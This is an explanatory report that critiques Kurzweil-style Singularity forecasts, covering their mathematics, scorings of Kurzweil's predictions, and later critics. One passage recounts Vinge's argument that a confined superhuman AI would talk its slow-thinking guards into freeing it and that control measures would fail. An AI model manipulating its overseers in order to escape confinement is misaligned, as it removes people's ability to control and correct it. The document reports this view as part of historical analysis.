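# Can society keep pace with the Singularity? Critiques of Kurzweil-style forecasts

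## What do Singularity forecasts say, and what do they assume about society?

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes too fast, or too strangely, for earlier expectations to hold, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people. The idea goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to spread it, through a series of books that predict when it will happen. People who expect the Singularity are called Singularitarians, and they usually want it and work towards it. Many of them are also transhumanists, who think people should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan.

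Some critics doubt that the machines will ever work as promised. Others accept that they will, but complain that forecasters ignore the laws, firms, schools and habits that would have to change before a new capability affected anyone's life. That complaint may be fair to some forecasts and not to others, because they make rather different claims. Judging it also requires separating how fast the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) grows from how fast the world changes in response, since a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

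### One name, three claims

The oldest argument still in circulation comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intellect far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this condition, but Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the same passage as an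 epigraph and ends the quotation just before it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, drew a further conclusion from Good's feedback loop. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Anything that ran those experiments faster still, whether a computer, a network or a person with a machine attached, would be as far from present humans as humans are from other animals. Vinge saw no reason why it should not build more intelligent successors on a shorter timescale, and he expected human models of the world to fail past that point. The idea came partly from science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate honestly, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", which had moved from millions of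 years away to the next few decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The claim about a runaway process is separate from the claim about the limits of prediction, and readers have not always accepted both. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's paper from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the novelists David Brin and Gregory Benford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, among others. The commentators criticized the claimed limit on prediction most often. Max More also doubted that the world could change within weeks. In his reply, Vinge conceded that he found a more intelligible kind of superhumanity increasingly plausible.

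Kurzweil (2001) starts instead with the pace of technology in general. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. A method that improves also attracts more money, which speeds up its improvement further. Any single method follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Kurzweil argued that when one method nears its ceiling, engineers move to another and the overall exponential growth continues.

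Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars and found continuous growth across electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The record is striking, but it covers four changes of technology within one industry, and his other examples (DNA sequencing, data storage, internet traffic) also come from information technology. In 2001 he nevertheless applied the law to "all of technology". By 2005 he made a narrower claim in reply to critics who said that huge investments in old equipment would hold back energy and transport. He said that exponential growth applies specifically to information processes, and that he expected nanotechnology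 to bring it to the other sectors later.

Kurzweil defines the Singularity loosely, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The LessWrong essay *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* describes this as vaguer than the earlier usage, in which the word meant the arrival of machine superintelligence and the breakdown of prediction that follows. Kurzweil rejects the idea that prediction breaks down. He expects people to merge with their machines, so only those who decline to would see a rupture, and he thinks people today can already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

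Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, a date he had already given in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He puts the Singularity in 2045 because he projects that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He has called his earlier predictions "reasonably accurate", which others dispute.

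### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known number in this literature is Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The claim assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and the total depends on which rate is applied to each decade. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the first runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, so the century yields 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If each decade counts at its starting rate, the total is 10 × (1 + 2 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years. If the rate rises continuously, as in a true exponential, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years.

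The headline therefore needs the most generous of these conventions, which the 2001 essay uses. Kurzweil writes there that the world will see a century of progress in only 25 calendar years, which is 20 + 40 + 40 at end-of-decade rates. Start-of-decade rates would give 50 years of progress. He gives a matching figure in a talk published by Edge as *The Singularity*, where he says that the twentieth century was worth 25 years of progress at the then-current rate and that the next 25 years will bring four times as much. Kurzweil's 2005 book is less consistent. It repeats the claim of a century in 25 years, but on the same page he writes that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years, until 2014, and the twenty after that only seven. End-of-decade counting would give the first twenty in ten.

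| How each decade counts | 21st century, in years at the 2000 rate | First 25 calendar years | 20th century | Calendar time for the first 20 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its closing rate | 20,460 | 100 | 20 | 10 years |
| Smoothly rising rate | 14,760 | 67 | 14 | 12.5 years |
| At its opening rate | 10,230 | 50 | 10 | 15 years |
| Kurzweil's own figures | about 20,000 | 100 | 25 (2001), 20 (2005) | 14 years (2005) |

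The factor of two matters little, since it is only one decade's growth on his curve. His other claim, that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last, comes out the same under every convention, because ten doublings always multiply by 1,024. A bigger problem is that Kurzweil defines a "year of progress" as the amount made in the year 2000 but never says what he is measuring.

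Progress could be measured in several ways, and they give different answers. If progress means computing power per dollar, which Kurzweil says doubles every year, then a single decade brings the thousandfold gain that he assigns to a whole century. If it means the time between major events, the answer depends on which events count. Kurzweil plots these intervals from the origin of life (two billion years until complex cells) to the personal computer (fourteen years until the World Wide Web). To answer the charge that he hand-picked the events, he overlays fifteen lists from other sources, all of which show the same acceleration. This addresses his personal bias but does less about a bias that all fifteen compilers may share, since people alive today remember recent inventions in finer detail than old ones and are apt to list more of them. An endnote to the book gives another measure, the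 time a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of Americans. This measures how quickly people adopt technology, so Kurzweil, whom critics accuse of ignoring society, has drawn a key rate from social data.

### Very fast and infinitely fast

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Neither Kurzweil nor Vinge expects anything in the real world to become infinite. Kurzweil writes that growth rates "will still be finite" but steep enough to look vertical, and Vinge told his commentators much the same in 1998.

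In ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms. The doubling time is constant, and x is finite at every date. If the speed of improvement instead rises with the square of the level, dx/dt = kx², a system twice as capable improves four times as fast. The solution is x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being true by that date. Good's feedback loop could follow either equation, depending on whether improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Good does not establish whether they do.

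The model in Kurzweil's 2001 essay predicts growth that stays finite on every date. It assumes that computing power per dollar rises in proportion to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too and gets what he calls double exponential growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising. The closed formula he prints has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a true double exponential, though his starting equations do lead to one.

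Critics have sometimes misread how Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate. In *Appendix L*, material he cut from a book for reasons of space, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil to be saying that the process doubles in fourteen years, doubles again in seven, "and so on", and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". On that reading it does, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... adds up to 28, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's sentence about fourteen years and then seven rather invites this mistake, but doubling times keep halving when growth is proportional to the square of the current level, whereas Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, successive blocks of twenty years' progress, measured at the starting rate, take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years, and progress never becomes infinite on any date.

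No point on an exponential curve is special. The "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says growth becomes noticeable and then explosive, moves whenever someone rescales the axes, which is why one critic titled an essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* with the history of the internet. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, and although the curve looked identical on a logarithmic plot, the consequences were far larger. This is a good answer, but 80 million nodes mattered because of the number of people and businesses in the world for them to connect. The threshold therefore depends on society, which the law of accelerating returns does not explain.

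### What the forecasters assume about everyone else

Of the Singularitarians, Kurzweil comes closest to the view that critics often attribute to all of them, that parliaments, courts and schools will speed up in step with computer chips. In the chapter of his 2005 book that answers critics, he responds to Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had objected that institutions tend to solve one era's problem and then obstruct the next. For example, political patronage included more people than rule by landed gentry had, the civil service cured the abuses of patronage, and then the civil service itself became a barrier to innovation. Kurzweil replies that institutions have always been conservative and that technology accelerated regardless. People find ways round them, as they were then using internet telephone calls to get round telecommunications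 rules, and devices become easier to use as they improve. He also thinks that society itself speeds up. He calls decentralised technology "a primary means for social change to accelerate" and the growing number of people who take part in social innovation "another reflection of the law of accelerating returns".

Kurzweil claims that new customs grow up alongside old institutions, with early adopters in front. This is much weaker than claiming that the old institutions will reform themselves on schedule. He allows that some people still want to live as people did in the seventh century, but thinks they hold nobody else back. His example of Internet telephony also favors his claim, because callers needed nobody's permission to try it.

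Kurzweil also assumes that opposition will be too weak to matter. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, warned that most Americans "will not simply sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into a digital paradise. Kurzweil answered that regulation had so far had no measurable effect on the trends he described, and that controversies end up "like stones in a stream, the flow of progress rushing around them". As evidence, he cites stem-cell research. When the US government restricted funding for work on embryonic cells, scientists pressed on with reprogramming skin cells, and California raised three billion dollars in bonds for the field. He thinks only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress. He repeated the point in January 2020, saying that no such technology had been "held up for one week by any of these debates".

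Kurzweil's trends mostly track the price and performance of information technology. Governments had seldom tried to slow it, so the smoothness of the trends is weak evidence about what would happen if governments tried. His water image concerns whether research continues, and leaves open whether hospitals, courts or labour markets adjust to the results. Someone could accept the image and still expect society to fall a long way behind.

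Vinge reached a similar conclusion by arguing that the competitive advantage of each advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so great that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His argument rests on a theory of society in which rival states and firms cannot commit to restraint, and it fails if they can agree on a limit and check each other's compliance.

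Vinge also held that superhuman intelligence would make institutions irrelevant. The change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules", and machines of the kind Good imagined would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He expected attempts at control to fail, and compared a confined machine to a person under house arrest whose guards think a million times more slowly. Over years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge thought building in strict rules would fail too, because they would make a machine less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

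Vinge expected institutions to be slow, so their slowness is no objection to his forecast. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he did not consider a Singularity. Evidence that people and organisations take up inventions slowly therefore counts somewhat against Kurzweil's picture of social change, but hardly at all against Vinge's. To answer Vinge, a critic would have to show that superhuman machines are not coming, or that they could not get much done in a slow world without people's cooperation.

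### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies now talk this way too. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, had already begun and would feel manageable to those living through it. In the summer of 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, compares these remarks with a more careful one from Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

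Axios explains the Singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is Good's intelligence explosion and has little to do with Kurzweil's transformed human life. There was real evidence that this acceleration had begun. Anthropic said its Claude models were already helping to build their successors and might soon automate nearly all AI research, and OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Musk argued in support that AI is "already superhuman at many things", but Good's definition requires a machine that is superhuman at every intellectual activity.

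Few of these statements address institutions. The clearest one that does comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, who wrote that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". Axios adds that even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside the laboratories, companies would still have to redesign their work, governments would have to acquire expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust systems that keep changing.

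## How accurate have Kurzweil's forecasts been?

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check than most futurists' because he dated them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The passages on 2009 and 2019 contain well over two hundred statements about computers, schools, medicine, business and war. Both years have passed, and published estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%. Much of the disagreement is about how to score his predictions, so the figures mean little without the scoring rules.

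### The scorings

Kurzweil was the first to grade his forecasts. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov listed on his blog, Accelerating Future, seven predictions for 2009 that he thought were wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book had made 108 predictions for that year. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Three more were partly correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he said was tongue in cheek, was wrong. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, combines the first two groups to give a score of 94.4%. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil had found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make 127 of 147, or 86%, which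 is the figure his admirers usually repeat.

In the October document, Kurzweil defends his verdicts one by one, and the defences show how he reached such a total. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He marks this correct because people wear iPods on their sleeves and carry phones in their pockets, citing a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, which he calls "essentially correct". To support this, he counts the phone, camera, notebook and printer of someone sitting at a desk and adds that a single device can hold several processors. Other verdicts are fair. In the 1990s he wrote that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which was a good call years before the iPhone.

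Kurzweil defends the predictions that came true late by saying that his critics never accused him of being a few years out. They said that he was wrong by decades or centuries, or that what he predicted would never happen. In a film he made about the Singularity, an artificial character fails the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell from conversation alone which party is the machine, in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was then correct. That is a good answer to critics who think the technology is impossible, but it fits poorly with his own reasons for forecasting. He says he took it up because inventions fail when inventors mistime them, and he holds that the pace of information technology is predictable. Rennie remarks that anyone who trusted the dates and launched a product that needed driverless cars or live speech translation could have been in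 trouble.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at the University of Oxford, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He asked for volunteers to rate them, posting on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit page about futurology. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part. According to the project's post on method, each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One person rated 10 and another rated all 172. The nine volunteers gave 531 ratings in total, about three per statement.

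Armstrong told assessors to judge each statement by what a reader in 1999 would have expected it to mean, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt where it was ambiguous. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years, to the end of 2011, and let trivial predictions count as true ("Computers will get faster" would have qualified). The assessors marked 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people collected points for good works, the figures were 30% and 57%. These volunteers chose which statements to mark, and most statements were marked by only one person, so the gap between the groups may be due largely to who marked which statements. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

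In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom marked every statement. This time there was no grace period, so a statement had to be true in 2019, and the assessors were told to ignore the pandemic that had just begun. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the sum is 101% because of rounding). The assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, marking them all false, and all five were about realistic virtual presence or touch at a distance. The statement with the best average mark was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second best was a better forecast, that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

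The lowest published accuracy figure comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who wanted to know which forecasting methods work. In 2022 he graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86% figure. Luu read each entry literally and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Of the 59 entries he thought he could grade, 4 passed, or 7%. Counting three borderline entries as passes raises this to 7 of 62, or 11%. Most of the successful predictions were unremarkable and could have been made without a law of accelerating returns. One was that the world economy would not have collapsed. Another was that cochlear implants (hearing devices surgically placed in the inner ear) would be in wide use, which they arguably already were in 1999.

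| Scoring | Predictions | Judges | Leeway on dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010, as told by IEEE Spectrum | 108 for 2009 | Himself | A few years | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | A few years | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, LessWrong and Reddit group | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | Two years | 42% at least weakly true, 46% at least weakly false |
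| *Assessing Kurzweil*, Youtopia group | 171 for 2009 | Volunteers earning points | Two years | 30% and 57% |
| Armstrong's 2020 exercise, as told by Slashdot | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | None | 24% and 67% |
| Luu | 59 for various dates up to 2019 | Himself | None | 7% correct |

### Why the scores differ

Words such as "common", "routinely" and "typically" account for much of the gap. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used in 2009 and marked this correct because makers of image sensors already stacked their circuits. Rennie cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would reach about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil was right that the chips existed and their use would spread, but most readers would still call "common" false.

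The scorers also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. For 2009, Armstrong once counted 63 paragraphs of prediction and his final list had 172, while Kurzweil counted 108 and then 147. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first statement false and the second true, so a single wrong idea scored 50%. Splitting can also lower the score when several statements depend on the same device and it doesn't exist. All-enveloping virtual reality appears in several of the 105 statements about 2019, so the 52% counts some of the same failure more than once. Luu, by contrast, failed a whole entry because of one wrong clause. He marked "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic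 algorithms are in wide use" as wrong because of the genetic algorithms, although neural networks were in wide use by 2019.

The same marks can yield different scores. Luu objects that Armstrong's 12% is a share of all the marks given, so statements that fewer assessors skipped count for more. When he averages the marks for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true", or 3%, while 32 round to "false" and the rest fall in between. His objection about skipping is strong for the 2009 exercise, which had three marks per statement, but much weaker for 2019, where people who marked every statement supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 marks. Luu's method is also biased, because an average over some thirty people rounds to "true" only if nearly all of them agree, and most of Kurzweil's statements are too loosely worded for that.

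Nobody knows how well an informed person in 1999 would have done, so none of the scores can measure skill. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far above chance because the statements were specific, but when a reader asked him for the chance rate, he called his view a subjective impression. Readers suggested controls that the scorings lacked, such as showing some assessors each statement with its meaning reversed, or having people mark a new set of predictions in advance.

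Luu also scored other forecasters by his rules, which allows a rough comparison. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about his own field, about 50%. That puts Kurzweil among his professional peers and well behind a specialist looking five to ten years ahead. Rennie points out that Kurzweil's most celebrated success, his 1990 prediction that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and information services, had a precedent in France's Minitel network. France had been handing out free Minitel terminals since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

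Despite their faults, the volunteer scores are the best evidence available, because the judges had no stake in the result and their instructions were public. The judges credited Kurzweil with somewhat under half of his ten-year forecasts and about a quarter of his twenty-year forecasts. The lost grace period explains only part of this drop in accuracy.

### What stopped the predictions that failed

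Some critics say that Kurzweil leaves society out. If that explains his misses, most of his failed predictions should concern things that engineers built but people or institutions declined to use. None of the scorings counts the misses by cause, so the classification below is original to this report. It covers 20 predictions for 2019 from Luu's list, each plainly false in the United States that year and specific enough that the cause of the miss can be identified. The sample is not random, and another reader might classify several entries differently.

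| What stood in the way by 2019 | Number | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had built it, or it cost too much or worked too badly | 12 | Glasses and contact lenses that beam virtual reality onto the retina; a single pair of glasses for both augmented and full virtual reality; computers made of nanotube lattices; convincing touch at a distance; reliable household robots; machines that let people with spinal injuries walk and climb steps; glasses that describe the world aloud, for blind and sighted people; computers doing most of the driving; a simulated person in most business transactions; simulated teachers doing most of the teaching; computer artists in every art; the end of spinning hard disks |
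| It existed, but people did not take it up | 4 | Speech and gestures in place of keyboards; computers inside furniture, walls and clothing; the near-disappearance of cables; the near-disappearance of paper |
| Law, public bodies or politics stood in the way | 4 | Automated driving systems on most roads; permanent recording of everything done in public places and workplaces; basic needs met for the underclass; a computer for every student |

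Most of the forecasts in the top row failed before society had a chance to accept or reject them. Chip makers never moved from silicon to nanotubes. Augmented and virtual reality still needed separate devices in 2019, and Luu notes that displays that superimposed images on the world had a narrow field of view. Spinning disks survived because electronic storage cost more, as Kurzweil had noted in 2010. Often the missing part was software. Kurzweil forecast simulated teachers, but *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post that quotes his original wording, points out that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it.

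Other forecasts missed because of people's choices, although the technology was available. Speech recognition was good enough for ordinary use by 2019, but people kept typing, and many readers still preferred paper. Chips were cheap enough to put in a chair, but few people wanted a computerised chair. Cameras were cheap everywhere, but Luu finds universal monitoring only in some public places in some countries, which suggests that politics made the difference. Rich countries could have afforded a computer for every student but chose to spend the money on other things.

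Several entries are doubtful. Regulators restricted where driverless cars could go in 2019, and schools would have been slow to hand teaching over to software even if good software had existed. Moving those two predictions out of the top row makes the split ten to ten. However, wireless devices and dictation often worked badly, and the automated highway lacked finished technology as well as funding. Moving those three into the top row instead leaves only five misses attributed to social lag. Social lag therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the sample, and the rest failed because the technology was late.

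This probably understates the lag, because there is no way to know whether people would have used a device that nobody has built. Even if the retinal displays had arrived in 2015, habit, price, fashion and the law could still have slowed their adoption. Institutions were the obstacle to remote teaching and meetings. Kurzweil had expected much teaching and many meetings to be remote by 2019. The tools existed, but most schools and firms ignored them until emergency pandemic rules in 2020 moved classes and offices online within weeks.

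The top row also changes with time. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's 2009 results observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate change in hardware and biology and does much better on software, and that several of his software predictions had come true only in the previous few years. Since then, working versions of the simulated teacher, the simulated sales clerk and the computer artist have all appeared. Kurzweil predicted the technology a few years too early, and nobody could have tested in 2019 how quickly schools, shops and audiences would adapt to it.

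### The curves behind the predictions

Kurzweil says that his most important predictions are implicit in his exponential graphs, so a list of predicted gadgets that have not appeared might not undermine his main thesis. But the dates for some of the predictions in those graphs have now passed.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would match the human brain, which he puts at 20 million billion calculations per second. That price is about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, enough to buy five of the fastest gaming graphics cards then on sale. Each card does about 13 trillion ordinary calculations per second, and the five together do 67 trillion. That is about 300 times too few, a gap that would take about eight years to close at one doubling a year. Luu does not grade this prediction because Kurzweil never specifies the kind of calculation. With the low-precision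 arithmetic that suits AI programs, the same five cards fall short by a factor of only a few tens. By either measure, computing power grew exponentially, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted.

Luu argues that this was foreseeable. Kurzweil had claimed that the growth of computing was itself speeding up, and Luu traces this claim to a curve that Kurzweil fitted through many points from the silicon era and one much older point, which bent the curve upwards. Engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduate courses taught this. Clock speeds were climbing exponentially when Kurzweil graphed them for *The Singularity Is Near*, but they stalled at about 3 or 4 billion cycles per second around the time the book came out. Kurzweil's answer is that engineers move to a new method when an old one runs out. They did so by running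 thousands of simple calculations in parallel on graphics chips, which helped to make modern AI possible, so his general picture has held up better than his predicted rate of growth.

Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy were much less accurate. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Kurzweil's 1999 book had put life expectancy above one hundred by 2019, but the American figure was about 79 and had recently been falling. By 2016 he expected gains to exceed a year per year in 2029, eighteen years later than he had forecast in 2001.

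Kurzweil explains that medicine has only recently become an information technology, and he points to the cost of reading DNA, which halved each year during the Human Genome Project. The cost did fall, but it measures how cheaply biologists can collect data about bodies. To turn that data into a treatment, researchers must find out what the genes do, design a drug and wait to see whether patients live longer, and those steps did not speed up along with sequencing.

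Theodore Modis, a physicist who compiled much of the milestone data that Kurzweil plots, thinks the whole graph is misleading. In a 2002 paper he argued that the intervals between great events, from the first life to the internet, fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, as well as an exponential one. On his logistic fit, the rate of change was near its peak around the turn of the millennium. It is hard to tell the two curves apart from past data. A logistic quantity with ceiling M and midpoint t₀ follows x = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), which long before the midpoint is almost exactly the exponential M e^(k(t − t₀)). The two differ by 3% five doubling times before the midpoint and by 11% three doubling times before it. At the midpoint, the logistic is half the exponential. The dates of events such as the origin of language or agriculture are too rough to reveal a gap of 11%.

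The curves do differ in what they imply next, and in 2021 Modis tried to use that difference to decide between them. He wrote that the exponential trend implied five events in the previous twenty years as important as the internet, the structure of DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy, and he could find none. This is a fair test of Kurzweil's claim, but it has two weaknesses. Modis decided for himself what counted as a milestone, which critics also fault Kurzweil for doing, and he stopped counting just before conversational AI reached the general public. Few people in late 2026 would leave that off the list, but it would still be only one of the five events the trend implied.

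In comments on Vinge's paper that Hanson collected in 1998, Alexander Chislenko suggested that forecasters keep finding steep curves because they track whichever quantity is growing most strikingly at the time, which is often one that is about to peak. Luu's review contains a good example, though he does not connect it with Chislenko. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate from travel speeds of 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 in 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. Nobody has since travelled much faster than the Apollo astronauts already had. Toffler also chose population growth, whose worldwide rate was then at its highest. Chislenko's objection applies less to Kurzweil's computing forecasts, which have long used the same measure, calculations per second per dollar, than to his use of a single century's machines as a guide to technology in general.

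### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

The best-known critique of the forecast of human-level AI itself is "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 *Technology Review* article by Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. They granted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level AI also needs far more capable software, which nobody can write without a scientific understanding of how human thinking works. They argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Each step therefore takes more effort than the last, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the Singularity was near.

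Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He argued that software had improved enormously, citing a report to the White House on one production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than fifteen years earlier. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain could not be as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared. The human genome, compressed to remove repetition, comes to about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that describes the brain, so he concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple, with a few patterns repeated hundreds of millions of times.

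The software example shows that algorithms can improve as fast as chips, but it concerns one well-defined problem on which programmers could measure every gain. The genome argument limits the length of the genetic instructions for building a brain, but it gives little indication of how hard it is to work out what those instructions do. Even a short computer program can be very difficult to understand. Biologists have had the whole genome since 2003, and they still cannot derive a working brain from it.

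Kurzweil and his critics Allen and Greaves both assumed that building human-level AI would require understanding human thinking first. Kurzweil expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the brain, and Allen and Greaves answered that this would take too long. Laboratories instead trained very large neural networks on text, images and problems with checkable answers, drawing only loosely on neuroscience. They did this without first understanding human thinking, and they still don't fully understand how the trained networks work. The complexity brake may still describe brain science and medicine well, but it failed as a reason to expect no human-level AI this century, because developers made progress without the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Kurzweil was right about the direction of progress but wrong about the method. Luu gave futurists credit in such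 cases, though he noted that a strict reading would not.

### Marking the critics

Few of Kurzweil's critics have made forecasts that can be scored as his have. Kaku called Kurzweil's predictions preposterous in 1997, but Kaku's own predictions scored 3% under Luu's rules, compared with 7% for Kurzweil's. Allen and Greaves's forecast runs to 2100, so it cannot be scored yet, although the argument for it has failed.

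In his 2011 essay "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", the novelist Charles Stross argued that human-equivalent AI was unlikely, chiefly because nobody would want it. Human intelligence evolved to keep primates alive, and customers have no use for a machine that sleeps, gets upset or has its own motives. He was right about what customers want, and companies do sell AI as a tool and an assistant. But he wrongly assumed that useful software would therefore stay narrow. A system that can take on any office task turned out to be a better product than a hundred that each do one, so commercial demand pushed developers towards more general systems.

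Ramez Naam, a novelist and former Microsoft engineer, argued more narrowly in 2014 that designing a better mind probably gets harder at each step, much as the computation needed to simulate a molecule rises far faster than the molecule's size. A self-improving machine's progress would therefore slow instead of accelerating. His objection is to the speed of takeoff, so it could hold even if human-level AI arrived next year, and nothing so far has refuted it.

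Unlike the other forecasters, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of dated predictions, on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. Most were more cautious than the mood of the time. In his third review, Brooks (2021) called one of his predictions hot-headed. Forecasters who review their own predictions every year may still be biased in their own favour, but they will find it hard to lose count of their failures or quietly redefine a prediction after the event.

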